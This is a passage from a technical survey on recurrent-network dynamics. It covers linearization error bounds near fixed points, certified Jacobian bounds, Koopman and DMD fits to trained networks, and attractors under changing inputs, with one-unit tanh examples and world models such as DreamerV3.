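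Sampling and tracing can also both miss an attractor. If its basin fills 0.01% of the sampled region, 10,000 random starts have a 37% chance of missing it. Tracing leaves out the basin's boundary if the search never found the saddle on it. Both methods would then assign the states in that basin to the wrong attractor. A region proved for another attractor cannot include those states, even if nobody knows the missed attractor exists.

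## How far from a fixed point the linear model stays accurate

A proved region of attraction shows where trajectories end, but not how closely the linear model follows them on the way. To use the linear model in a proof, we need a radius around the fixed point and a bound on the error within that radius, and the Hartman–Grobman theorem provides neither.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem leaves open

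The theorem guarantees only that, in some neighbourhood of a hyperbolic fixed point, there are coordinates in which the network behaves like its linear model. Graça, Zhong and Dumas (2012), in *The connection between computability of a nonlinear problem and its linearization*, point out that the classical proofs are not constructive. They prove that, for differential equations, a program can compute both the neighbourhood and the coordinates from the equations, but not that the computation is fast or that the neighbourhood is large.

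At an attractor, the linear coordinates can be extended to distant states, so the size of the neighbourhood isn't the main problem. *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces* (2017) describes how to do this by running the system until it enters the neighbourhood, reading off the coordinates there, and running the linear model backward for the same time. In the one-unit network with b = 0, this covers the whole basin of +0.9575. But near zero, the edge of the basin, each halving of h delays the arrival by about one step and so multiplies the linear coordinate by about six. The coordinates therefore stretch distances without limit as h approaches zero.

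The distortion can also hide how fast a system settles. *Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity* (2025) extends the theorem to stable equilibria that attract nearby states, even if they are not hyperbolic, and the linear system can always be dy/dt = −y. For example, dx/dt = −x³ becomes dy/dt = −y if y = e^(−1/(2x²)) for positive x. Here y decays exponentially, while x slows down more and more as it approaches zero. At x = 0.1, y is about 2 × 10⁻²².

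Smoother coordinates would distort less, but they don't always exist. *Smooth Linearization of Nonautonomous Differential Equations with a Nonuniform Dichotomy* (2019) cites a counterexample by Hartman in which a relation between the eigenvalues rules out continuously differentiable coordinates. *Linearization and Hölder Continuity for Nonautonomous Systems* (2020) says the coordinates are in general only Hölder continuous, so a small distance d can become as large as Cdᵞ, where C is a constant and γ may be below 1.

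*Topological shadowing and the Grobman-Hartman Theorem* (Zgliczyński, 2014) estimates γ. For an attractor with only a slight nonlinearity, the estimate is close to the logarithm of the slowest eigenvalue divided by the logarithm of the fastest. With eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.1, γ is about 0.0004, so the guarantee allows states a millionth apart to end up 0.99C apart. The real distortion may be much smaller, but the guarantee is almost useless for a network with long memory.

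Zgliczyński also bounds how far the change of coordinates moves a state. Suppose the linear part multiplies disturbances by at least c_u > 1 in the repelling directions and by at most c_s < 1 in the attracting ones. If the nonlinear remainder is at most M and its derivative is small enough, no state moves farther than the larger of 2M/(c_u − 1) and 2M/(1 − c_s). At the one-unit network's unstable point, states within 0.05 of zero move at most 0.0053. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, the bound is 2,000M.

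### The error in one step

Taylor's theorem gives a more direct bound, in the original coordinates. Let K be the largest second derivative of F, in any direction, between h* and h* + δ. At h*, the linear model has the right value and the right slope, so the error starts at zero with zero slope. Its slope can then grow by at most K per unit of distance. Adding up this slope along the way gives

|F(h* + δ) − h* − Jδ| ≤ ½K|δ|²

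In the one-unit network, the second derivative is −8t(1 − t²), where t = tanh(2h + b). Its size is largest when t² = 1/3, where it is about 3.08. The one-step error is therefore at most 1.54 times the squared distance, for every h and b. To keep it below 0.01, the distance must be below √(0.01/1.54), or about 0.081. At that distance below the attractor the true error is only 0.0023, because the second derivative there is much smaller than 3.08. Using the largest second derivative within the radius, instead of the largest anywhere, gives a better result:

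| Radius within which the one-step error stays below 0.01 (b = 0) | Attractor | Unstable point |
|---|---|---|
| From the bound 3.08 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| From the largest second derivative within the radius | 0.139 | 0.110 |
| True value | 0.160 | 0.157 |

Adding noise of up to 0.01 per step makes the linear model a sound abstraction of the network within 0.081 of the fixed point. Covering a larger region requires joining several such models.

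For a network h' = tanh(Wh + b) with many units, the same argument bounds the error by 0.385‖W‖²|δ|², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The number of units doesn't appear in this formula, but if all units deviate equally from the fixed point, the same radius allows a smaller deviation per unit in a larger network. If ‖W‖ = 2, the radius is again 0.081, which allows each unit in a network of 1,024 to deviate by only about 0.0025.

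### The error over many steps

Let dₙ be the network's true distance from the fixed point after n steps and eₙ the linear model's error. Each step multiplies the old error by J and adds a new one-step error, so

|eₙ₊₁| ≤ ‖J‖|eₙ| + ½K|dₙ|²

and the true distance satisfies |dₙ₊₁| ≤ ‖J‖|dₙ| + ½K|dₙ|². The table applies both formulas to the one-unit network. One run starts 0.1 below the attractor and the other starts 0.01 from the unstable point.

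| Step | Attractor: true error | Attractor: bound | Unstable point: true error | Unstable point: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0154 | 0.000003 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.000003 | 0.00002 | 0.014 | 0.090 |

Near the attractor, the error carried over from earlier steps shrinks by a factor of six per step and the state moves closer to the fixed point, so the error decays to zero. If the same noise keeps disturbing both the network and the linear model while the network stays within 0.081 of the attractor, the error settles below 0.01/(1 − 0.166), or 0.012. Near the unstable point, the carried-over error doubles at every step and the error added at each step also grows, so starting at half the distance keeps the linear model accurate for only about one more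 step.

At a saddle, the linear model can also predict the wrong destination. Take the system h' = 2h + g² and g' = 0.5g, which has a saddle at the origin. The linear model drops g², so it predicts that a state starting at h = 0, g = 0.1 will converge to the saddle. In the real system, the first step raises h to 0.01, after which h more than doubles at every step and exceeds 0.7 after seven steps. The true boundary between states that diverge toward negative h and states that diverge toward positive h is the curve h = −(4/7)g², but the linear model puts it at h = 0. The linear model therefore predicts the wrong direction for every state between these two boundaries, however close the state is to the saddle.

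### Drift at slow points

A slow point s adds another error if the linear model ignores the network's motion there, m = F(s) − s. The disturbance then follows

δ' = m + Jδ + remainder

Sussillo and Barak include this constant term in their linear models, although they found it negligible in practice. Whether it is negligible depends on how long the model has to run. Along a direction with eigenvalue 1, the drift after n steps is n|m|, so it exceeds a disturbance of size |δ| after |δ|/|m| steps. With the loosest cutoff in the earlier table, |m| can be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the drift then exceeds a disturbance of 0.1 after about 700 steps. If the eigenvalue is 0.99, this takes only about 210 steps, because the disturbance decays.

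The drift is much faster at the ghost in the one-unit network with b = 0.543, where the unit moves by about 0.005 per step. In a linear model without the drift, a unit that starts 0.06 below the ghost stays there forever. With the drift included, it gets to 0.06 above the ghost in 24 steps. The real unit takes 19 steps because the quadratic term adds to its speed.

### Disturbances that grow before they decay

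A small disturbance eventually decays if all the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, but it may grow first. This can happen when the Jacobian is non-normal, meaning it has no complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, yet it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (4, 0.5) after one step and (4, 0.25) after two. The disturbance stays larger than its original size for five steps.

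This growth shrinks the region where the linear model is accurate. A disturbance four times as large can have a quadratic error 16 times as large. The bound from the recursion above also becomes far too loose. Since ‖J‖ is 4.06, it allows growth by a factor of more than a million over ten steps, while the disturbance (0, 1) has shrunk to length 0.08. We can tighten the bound by measuring distance differently, as the matrix P did in the quadratic Lyapunov functions. If we divide the first coordinate by 16, each step shrinks every disturbance to at most 64% of its size. However, a ball in the new distance is a long ellipse in the old one, and the Taylor bound has to hold throughout that ellipse.

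Strong non-normality also occurs in a large trained network. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) analysed the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates 4,096 neurons over 50 internal steps. Hannagan froze the network's memory at each step and searched for the fixed point of the resulting map. At the fixed points found, the largest eigenvalue had a median size of 0.15, but the largest possible stretch in one step had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74. Training raised the ratio of stretch to eigenvalue from about 7 to about 23.

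The states the network visited did not show this stretching. Their distance from the current fixed point typically shrank to 11% of its previous value in one step, close to the 14% predicted from the eigenvalues. A proof that covers every state near the fixed point still has to allow for the directions that stretch.

### Checks on sampled states

Most fixed-point studies test the linear model only on states the network visits. For their sine-wave network, Sussillo and Barak compared the linear and quadratic terms of the Taylor expansion along all 51 trajectories. The linear term was always at least twice as large, which supports their use of linear models far from the fixed points. But a linear model can pass this test and still have large errors. In the one-unit network, the linear term is twice the quadratic one at a distance of 0.261 from the attractor. At that distance below the attractor,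 the true error is 70% of the linear term, because the higher-order terms add to the quadratic one.

Smith and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the network's state and the linear prediction, divided by the size of the state. This measure can make a poor model look good when the network moves slowly. At the ghost with b = 0.543, a model that predicts no movement would have an error of only 0.7%.

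An average or maximum over sampled states does not bound the values at unsampled states. If all the samples from the one-unit network are above 0.9, the largest second derivative among them is at most 0.78, about a quarter of the true maximum. Methods that estimate a network's sensitivity by sampling its derivatives have the same weakness. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes one such method, CLEVER, as combining random gradient samples with extreme value theory.

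### Certified bounds on the Jacobian

For larger networks, we can bound the error by proving a limit on how much the Jacobian changes within a region. If no Jacobian in the region differs from J by more than Δ, the one-step error is at most Δ|δ|. For feedforward networks, *RecurJac* (2018) bounds every entry of the Jacobian over the whole region, working through the layers from bounds on each unit's input. The method covers tanh, sigmoid and ReLU units, so it applies to one step of a tanh recurrent network with constant input, which is a single-layer feedforward network.

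Most other work bounds only the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch a difference between two inputs. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard, so certified methods compute an upper bound. The simplest method multiplies together the largest stretch factor of each layer. For 16 steps of the one-unit network, this gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536. If we know that the state stays between 0.9 and 1, where the slope is at most 0.21, the bound falls to about 10⁻¹¹.

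*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses local information of this kind. The method works layer by layer, narrowing the range of slopes each unit can have, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. For very small regions, its bounds came close to the norm of the Jacobian at the centre. A small Lipschitz constant shows that differences stay small, but not that the linear model predicts them well.

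Certified bounds also exist for recurrent networks with tanh-type units. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) treats each time step as a layer and bounds how much changes in the inputs and the starting state can affect the final output. On networks that predict the levels in a system of water tanks, the bound was about 1% above the largest sensitivity found by sampling and searching for short sequences, and about 30% above it for long ones. The true maximum lies between that sensitivity and the bound. Using known limits on the inputs tightened the bounds only modestly.

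Bounding each entry of the Jacobian separately gives a looser bound on the whole matrix as networks get wider, because the bound must hold even if every entry takes its worst value at once. If each entry of a 1,024 × 1,024 Jacobian J is uncertain by 0.001, the errors together can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.02. With random signs, they would stretch it by a factor of only about 0.06. Because 1.02 is greater than 1, this bound could not prove that disturbances shrink even if J were zero.

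Gates loosen the bounds further. In a gated recurrent unit, an update gate z mixes the old value h with a candidate c to give h' = (1 − z)h + zc. The Jacobian then includes the term (c − h)z(1 − z)u, where u is a weight into the gate. Since c and h are between −1 and 1 and z(1 − z) is at most ¼, this term can be as large as |u|/2. A bound that treats c, h and z as independent must allow for this maximum, even if the trained network can never produce the combination of values that reaches it. Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite stability conditions for gated recurrent units and LSTMs, and these conditions can guarantee that a finite Lipschitz constant exists. No published method appears to certify how much the Jacobian of a gated network as large as DreamerV3's varies around a fixed point.

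## Linear models fitted to trajectories

The linear model at a fixed point is accurate only near that point. Another way to get a linear model is to record the network's states as it runs and fit a matrix to them, which requires no search for fixed points. A matrix fitted to the states alone is usually a poor model of a nonlinear network, so most methods also include functions of the state, such as squares and products. The idea behind these methods goes back to Bernard Koopman in 1931.

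### The Koopman operator

Hold the input constant, and let g be any function that assigns a number to each hidden state, such as the activity of one unit. The Koopman operator 𝒦 turns g into the function that gives the value of g one step later:

(𝒦g)(h) = g(F(h))

This operator is linear even when F is not, because the later value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their later values. However, 𝒦 acts on all functions of the state, which form an infinite-dimensional space.

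An eigenfunction φ is a function that each step multiplies by a constant: φ(F(h)) = λφ(h). The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. For a stable equilibrium in continuous time, the linear coordinates that extend over the whole basin are eigenfunctions. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) notes that |φ| is then a Lyapunov function on the basin, under mild conditions on the eigenvalues. In the one-unit network with b = 0, the stretched coordinate from the last section is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.166.

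### Fitting the matrix

To approximate 𝒦 with a matrix, choose M functions and collect their values at h in a vector Ψ(h). Then take N pairs of states (hₙ, hₙ′), where hₙ′ follows hₙ, and find the matrix K that minimizes

Σ |Ψ(hₙ′) − KΨ(hₙ)|²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

K = Ψ(H′) Ψ(H)⁺

where Ψ(H) has one column for each starting state, Ψ(H′) has one for each next state, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. If the functions are just the entries of h, the method is dynamic mode decomposition (DMD). With other functions it is extended DMD.

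The saddle system from the last section, h' = 2h + g² and g' = 0.5g, shows how much one extra function can help. Let u = g². At the next step u becomes (0.5g)² = 0.25u, so

h' = 2h + u

g' = 0.5g

u' = 0.25u

This system is linear and exact at every state. Without noise, extended DMD recovers it from three pairs of states if the three vectors (h, g, g²) are linearly independent. The eigenfunction with eigenvalue 2 is h + (4/7)g². It is zero exactly on the curve h = −(4/7)g², which is the true boundary that the linear model at the saddle gets wrong.

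### Three fixed points in the one-unit network

The one-unit network is harder. With b = 0 and sample states spread evenly between −1 and 1, DMD gives h' = 1.23h. This slope matches neither the unstable point (2) nor the attractors (0.166), and the model diverges from every state except zero. Adding the function u = h³ gives

h' ≈ 1.73h − 0.85u

u' ≈ 0.79h + 0.22u

The typical error in h after one step is now only 0.03. But the matrix has eigenvalues 0.975 ± 0.301i, so the model oscillates with a period of about 21 steps. Starting from h = 0.5, it rises to 1.11, then falls and becomes negative at the ninth step. The real unit settles at +0.9575 without oscillating, so the oscillation is a false mode produced by the fit.

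More functions can reduce the error, but no finite set of continuous functions that includes h can remove it. At a fixed point, φ(h*) = λφ(h*), so an eigenfunction must be zero at all three fixed points unless λ = 1. If λ = 1, then φ keeps its value along every trajectory. Every positive state converges to +0.9575, so φ has the same value at all of them, and by continuity also at zero. The same holds on the negative side. Every continuous eigenfunction therefore has equal values at all three fixed points, and no weighted sum of such functions can equal h. (A similar argument covers matrices that lack a full set of eigenvectors.)

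### The theorem on several limit sets

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove a general result for differential equations. A limit set is the set of states that a trajectory keeps returning to or approaches in the long run, such as a fixed point or a limit cycle. Unstable fixed points and saddles count too, because a trajectory that starts there stays there. The theorem has four conditions:

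- The region of states is path-connected, so that a continuous path joins any two states in it.
- Every trajectory stays in a closed and bounded part of the region.
- The region has at most countably many limit sets.
- The functions are continuous and evolve exactly as a finite-dimensional linear system.

The functions then map all the limit sets to the same place, so they cannot distinguish one attractor from another. The proof relies on the basins in a linear system being closed. If the functions mapped two limit sets to different places, they would divide a connected region into countably many separate closed pieces, which is impossible.

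Liu and colleagues also consider functions learned from data. Any continuous function that separates two limit sets fails to fit the data perfectly once the samples are dense enough and the time between them is short enough. A function that fits imperfectly can still separate them, as the h and h³ model does.

In *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023) construct smooth systems with any finite number of isolated equilibria that do become exactly linear. Some trajectories in these systems run off to infinity, which the theorem's conditions exclude. They add that several stable equilibria, or a trajectory from one equilibrium to another, would also rule out a smooth linear version. The continuous-time one-unit network has both. The theorem does not apply to a perfect line attractor, which has uncountably many fixed points.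 Networks that store a running total may therefore suit a linear fit better than networks that store bits.

### Discontinuous and local functions

The obstruction disappears if the functions that map the original system to the linear one can be discontinuous. Liu and colleagues describe such functions, which convert a one-dimensional system with three equilibria into du/dt = v, dv/dt = 0 without merging any states. Between two neighbouring equilibria, v is a constant that identifies the interval and u is v times the elapsed time. The linear system is exact but not very useful, since u grows forever while the real state settles.

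The sign of h is a more useful discontinuous function for the one-unit network. It never changes along a trajectory, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, and it is also the stored bit. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (2026) looks for functions of this type in the Duffing system, a damped oscillator with two resting positions. Extended DMD with polynomials of degree up to 6 failed to recover the two basins, mainly because polynomials are continuous. The paper's own method, which uses a neural network, found functions that were nearly constant on each basin, but it does not certify the basin boundaries.

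The other option is a separate linear model for each basin. For dx/dt = x − x³, the function y = 1/x² − 1 satisfies dy/dt = −2y on both sides of zero but becomes infinite at zero. *Data-Driven Linearization of Dynamical Systems* (2024) proves more generally that if a system has a continuously differentiable linearization near a fixed point, at least one of the main eigenfunctions grows without bound at the edge of that point's basin. Simply joining the local models therefore does not give a usable model of the whole state space. Eigenfunctions can still reproduce the state in a weaker sense than exact agreement everywhere, according to *On the lifting and reconstruction of nonlinear systems with multiple invariant sets* (2023).

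A local model also needs a rule for deciding which basin a state is in. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) trains a network to learn this rule from trajectories without basin labels. A proof would still require verifying the learned boundary.

### Fits to trained sequence networks

*A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021) applied a fit of this kind to two trained networks. Naiman and Azencot recorded the hidden states, expressed them in their principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) and fitted one matrix that maps each state to the next. They added no nonlinear functions, so this is a form of DMD. They also left out the inputs and treated the input sequence as part of the unknown dynamics.

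One network was a GRU with 256 units, trained to classify IMDB film reviews. The fitted matrix had four eigenvalues with magnitude above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. Naiman and Azencot found that two of the eigenvectors highlighted positive words and the complex pair highlighted negative ones. Another eigenvector highlighted phrases such as "not bad". The second network was an LSTM that reconstructed heartbeat recordings and flagged those it reconstructed badly. Different pairs of eigenvectors reproduced different parts of a normal beat, such as its highest peak.

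Naiman and Azencot argue that fixed-point analysis is local and may give inconsistent results, while their matrix describes the network globally. They also contrast their four slow modes with the single one that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in 2019. The contrast partly depends on the threshold. An eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 words, and the next two modes in the earlier study have about the same time constant. Padding may also have contributed, because they extended every review to 1,000 steps. Fewer than 2% of reviews reach 800 words, so in nearly every review at least a fifth of the steps contain no text. A network at rest during those steps would produce eigenvalues close to 1.

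When Naiman and Azencot replaced the network's update with the matrix, the classifications agreed with the network's more than 99% of the time for reviews and more than 97% for heartbeats. However, each prediction started from the network's true previous state, and at the end of a review, a model that simply repeated that state might do nearly as well. The average squared error, as a fraction of the state's squared size, was 0.095 for reviews and 0.0056 for heartbeats, or typical errors of 31% and 7%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported an error of about 10% for linear models at fixed points in a different network, but their models had the advantage of being given the next word.

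### Building a recurrent network from a fit

Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues (2024), in *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks*, used extended DMD to construct networks instead of analysing them. Each hidden unit supplies one function, σ(w·h + b). To set w and b, they draw two states from the data and point w from one to the other, favouring pairs between which the dynamics change steeply. Least squares then gives K, a matrix B for the inputs and a matrix C that converts the functions back into a state:

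h' = C(Kσ(Wh + b) + Bσ(Wₓx + bₓ))

The method requires no gradient descent, and training was much faster than with backpropagation at comparable forecasting accuracy. It needs data from which the states can be constructed directly, so it does not suit tasks such as translation, where a network has to learn its own hidden state.

These networks are nonlinear because they recompute the functions from h at every step. Doing the same in the fit with h and h³, by recomputing u as the cube of the predicted h, gives h' = 1.73h − 0.85h³. This model has attractors at about ±0.93, so it can store a bit again, but an analyst would have to study it as a nonlinear system.

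### Comparing networks through fitted matrices

Fitted matrices also offer a way to compare networks without finding their fixed points. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, call their method dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It combines each state with a series of earlier ones, reduces the result to a chosen number of dimensions and fits a matrix by least squares. The distance between two networks with matrices A₁ and A₂ is

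d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices C, which represent rotations and reflections.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks with 50 units each on the three-bit memory task. Comparing the shapes of their trajectories grouped the networks by architecture, but the DSA distances between them were all close to zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that such networks have similar fixed-point graphs. Ostrow and colleagues also adjusted the inputs to three systems so that their average trajectories were the same. One system had two attractors, one had a line attractor and one had a single stable point. Using noisy individual runs, DSA distinguished the systems almost perfectly.

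Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) were also mostly favourable to DSA in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*. Of the three measures they tested, only DSA responded as expected when recurrent networks had learned some of the parts of a combined task. But DSA also gave the distance farthest from zero for two noisy copies of the same attractor, so a single DSA value is hard to interpret without a comparison.

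The most serious criticism concerns the restriction to orthogonal matrices. Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one turns it into the other, and Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from this. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that it can fail in both directions. The non-normal matrix from the last section, with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), illustrates one of them. Dividing the first coordinate by 16 changes the rows to (0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5). The system is the same, yet the formula gives a distance of 3.75. (DSA rescales its data before fitting, which removes some differences of this kind.)

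Godara and colleagues relabelled the states of a simple contracting system in one experiment with the full method. The DSA distance, scaled for the number of dimensions, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. The distance given by their alternative method, which searches only over real relabellings, stayed below about 0.08, although they had specified the family of relabellings in advance. They also give two systems with different numbers of periodic points whose Koopman operators match exactly after a change of coordinates. A DSA distance of zero therefore does not prove that two networks have the same fixed points.

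DSA also ignores inputs, as Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out, so two similar networks may look different if they receive different inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) extends DSA to separate a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs. A comparison of world models would need this separation, since actions drive them at every step.

### What a fit can show

A fitted linear model can miss an attractor outside its data, as can a fixed-point search that starts from recorded states. Suppose we record the one-unit network only between 0.9 and 1 and fit a slope and a constant. The model is very accurate in that range, but it maps −0.5 to about +0.71, while the real unit moves to −0.76.

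False modes are easier to detect when the update map F is available, as it is for any trained network. One can check whether a fitted eigenfunction φ satisfies φ(F(h)) = λφ(h) at new states. Fixed points are useful for this check because φ must be zero there unless λ = 1. The oscillating mode in the one-unit fit fails this test at the fixed points ±0.9575. *Koopman operator theory* (2026) mentions versions of extended DMD that avoid such spurious eigenvalues.

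The error of a fit has two parts. One comes from having a finite number of samples, N. Fassler, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator*, prove that this part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. In some structured settings it shrinks much faster. The other part comes from the choice of functions, and more data cannot reduce it. The one-unit model with h and h³ is already the fit that unlimited, evenly spread samples would give, and it still oscillates.

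Bounds on both parts of the error together exist, but *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) reports that those for ordinary extended DMD limit only the average squared error. An average squared error of 10⁻⁶ still allows an error of 0.1 on 0.01% of the region. Kernel methods, which replace the list of functions with a measure of similarity between states, also allow finite-data bounds on the full error, according to *Koopman operator theory*. *Improved error bounds for Koopman operator and reconstructed trajectories approximations* (Olguín, Osses and Ramírez, 2025) proves a kernel bound that shrinks as 1/√N and extends it to average trajectories. The bound holds with a chosen probability because the samples are random.

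No one appears to have applied any of these bounds to a trained recurrent network. Samples would be easy to get, since anyone with the weights can compute the next state from any starting state. It would be harder to find a set of functions that is nearly closed under the network's update, and then to bound their error at every state in the region rather than on average.

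## Fixed points under changing inputs and actions

A fixed point is defined for a constant input, but a world model receives a new action at almost every step of a rollout, so its update map changes before the state can settle. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe the usual approach to such networks as three steps: find the fixed points under a constant input, linearize around them, then work out how changing inputs alter the linear behaviour. Their own analysis concentrates on the first step, but the third is the hardest for a world model.

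### A family of fixed points

Write the update map as F(h, a), where a is the action, and hold the random part of the state constant for now. Each action has its own fixed points, which solve h* = F(h*, a). If a changes slightly, a fixed point moves smoothly as long as its Jacobian J has no eigenvalue of exactly 1:

dh*/da = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

The fixed points therefore form families indexed by the action. In the one-unit network h' = tanh(2h + b), we can treat b as the action. The formula becomes

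dh*/db = (1 − h*²)/(1 − 2(1 − h*²))

At b = 0, the derivative of h* with respect to b is about 0.1 for both attractors, so raising b by 0.1 moves each up by only about 0.01. The denominator reaches zero at h* = ±0.707, where the slope of the map is 1.

A change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. When b rises to about 0.533, the negative attractor and the unstable point disappear in a fold bifurcation. By symmetry, the positive attractor disappears when b falls to about −0.533. The network has two attractors between these values and one outside them. In larger networks, an eigenvalue can also reach −1, or a complex pair can reach the unit circle. The fixed point then remains but becomes unstable, and the network often settles into a cycle instead.

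Suppose b rises slowly from −0.8 to 0.8 and then falls again. The state follows its attractor until that attractor disappears, and then it has to switch to the other one:

| b | State while b rises | State while b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.992 | −0.992 |
| −0.5 | −0.986 | +0.802 |
| 0 | −0.958 | +0.958 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | +0.986 |
| 0.8 | +0.992 | +0.992 |

This dependence on the path is called hysteresis. At b = 0.5, the present action is not enough to predict the state, because the state also depends on which attractor it was following. A sound abstraction of the network must track both the action and the attractor.

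The switch also takes time. At b = 0.8 there is no negative fixed point, but a unit that starts at −0.9575 moves through −0.81, −0.67, −0.49 and −0.19 before it reaches +0.40. If b returns to 0 after four steps, the unit goes back to −0.9575. If b returns to 0 after five steps, the unit is already past zero and settles at +0.9575. A brief action can therefore remove the attractor that the state was following without making the state switch.

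### Why stability under each action is not enough

The earlier matrices with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), (2, 0.5) are each stable but make the state grow when they alternate. Alternation can also change the number of attractors. In the one-unit network, holding b at 0.8 leaves a single attractor at +0.992, and holding it at −0.8 leaves one at −0.992, so either action, if it lasts, erases whatever the unit was storing. But the unit can store a bit if b alternates between the two values at every step. If it starts at +0.9575, it ends up moving between 0.824 and 0.985, and if it starts at −0.9575, it ends up moving between −0.824 and −0.985.

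Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, construct an extreme case. They define two maps from one function f:

f₀(x) = f(x) + 1

f₁(x) = f(x − 1)

Applying f₀ and then f₁ gives f(f(x)), because the two shifts cancel. For a suitable choice of f, f₀ and f₁ each have a single fixed point that attracts every state, while f(f(x)) has infinitely many stable fixed points. A complete and correct list of fixed points for every action would not reveal the stable fixed points of f(f(x)).

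One remedy is to require every action to last for a minimum number of steps, called a dwell time. In n steps, either of the two matrices above can stretch a vector by a factor of at most

(2n + √(4n² + 1))/2ⁿ

This is 1.004 for n = 4 and 0.63 for n = 5. If every action lasts at least five steps, the state shrinks during each action, whatever the order. Alternating actions every four steps still makes the state grow by 0.8% every eight steps.

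Ashwin and Ceni prove a nonlinear version for a finite set of inputs. They assume that under each input, the basins of a finite number of stable fixed points fill the state space, apart from a set of zero volume. They also assume that no attractor for one input lies on a basin boundary for another. A network that has settled under one input therefore lies in the basin of a particular attractor under the next, so we can trace the sequence of attractors it visits as the input changes. If every input lasts long enough, the network has at least as many stable responses as there are distinct sequences. It can have more because new attractors can appear near a basin boundary. A policy that can change its action at every step doesn't guarantee that each input lasts long enough for the theorem to apply.

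A common Lyapunov function removes the need for a dwell time because it decreases under every action, and therefore under every sequence of actions. If the fixed point moves with the action, the function cannot measure the distance to it, but it can measure the distance between two copies of the network that receive the same actions. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem of this type in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*. Suppose the state cannot leave a closed, bounded and convex region under any allowed input, and every Jacobian in that region multiplies the length of any vector by at most μ < 1. Then for every input sequence, all trajectories in the region converge to a single one, and the distance between any two is multiplied by at most μ at each step.

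The one-unit network passes this test on two separate intervals if b stays between −0.5 and 0.5. From any state between 0.802 and 1, the next state is also in that interval, and the slope there is at most 0.714. The difference between two copies that start in the interval shrinks by more than 99% in 16 steps. The same holds between −1 and −0.802. So no sequence of actions that keeps b in this range can flip a bit stored in either interval, even though the fixed points keep moving. The two intervals can therefore serve as abstract states under every policy that keeps b in this range.

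Designers can try to build this property into a world model. In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace DreamerV3's recurrent update with a mostly linear one. Its main matrix consists of two-dimensional blocks that each rotate the state and scale it by a bounded factor, so the matrix stretches no vector by more than the largest factor, ρ. But the update also includes products of the action and the state, which change the effective matrix with every action, so bounding ρ alone does not rule out growth. If these products add at most η to the maximum stretch, ρ + η < 1 is enough to bring two copies closer under every action sequence, leaving aside the contribution of the random state. The paper's bound on rollout error also separates growth caused by the main matrix from growth caused by the action terms.

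In simulation, their agent outperformed DreamerV3 on eight of nine control tasks and raised the success rate of a drone navigating by laser sensor from 53.8% to 73.8%. The setting with the strongest contraction did not always perform best, which fits the trade-off between stability and memory.

### Attractors that belong to an input sequence

When the input keeps changing, trajectories can still approach a moving state, even though the network has no fixed one. Ceni and colleagues define a stable response as a trajectory that follows the given input sequence through its whole past and future and uniformly attracts its neighbours. The echo index is the number of such responses, provided that they stay apart and together attract almost every starting state. It depends on both the network and the input sequence. The one-unit network has an echo index of 2 when b alternates between 0.8 and −0.8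 at every step. If each value lasts ten steps, the index is 1, because ten steps bring all starting states between −1 and 1 to within a millionth of each other.

Ceni and colleagues prove that small enough inputs preserve a network's separate attractors if each attractor draws in nearby states at every step. Large enough inputs generally leave only one response, because they push every tanh unit into the range where its slope is almost zero. To show what happens in between, they simulated the unit h' = tanh(1.01h + b), which has attractors near ±0.17 when b = 0 and loses one when |b| exceeds about 0.0007. With random inputs of at most 0.0006, the unit kept two stable responses. With inputs of up to 0.01, it had only one, which jumped between the neighbourhoods of the two old attractors. With inputs of up to 0.05, the single response fluctuated around zero.

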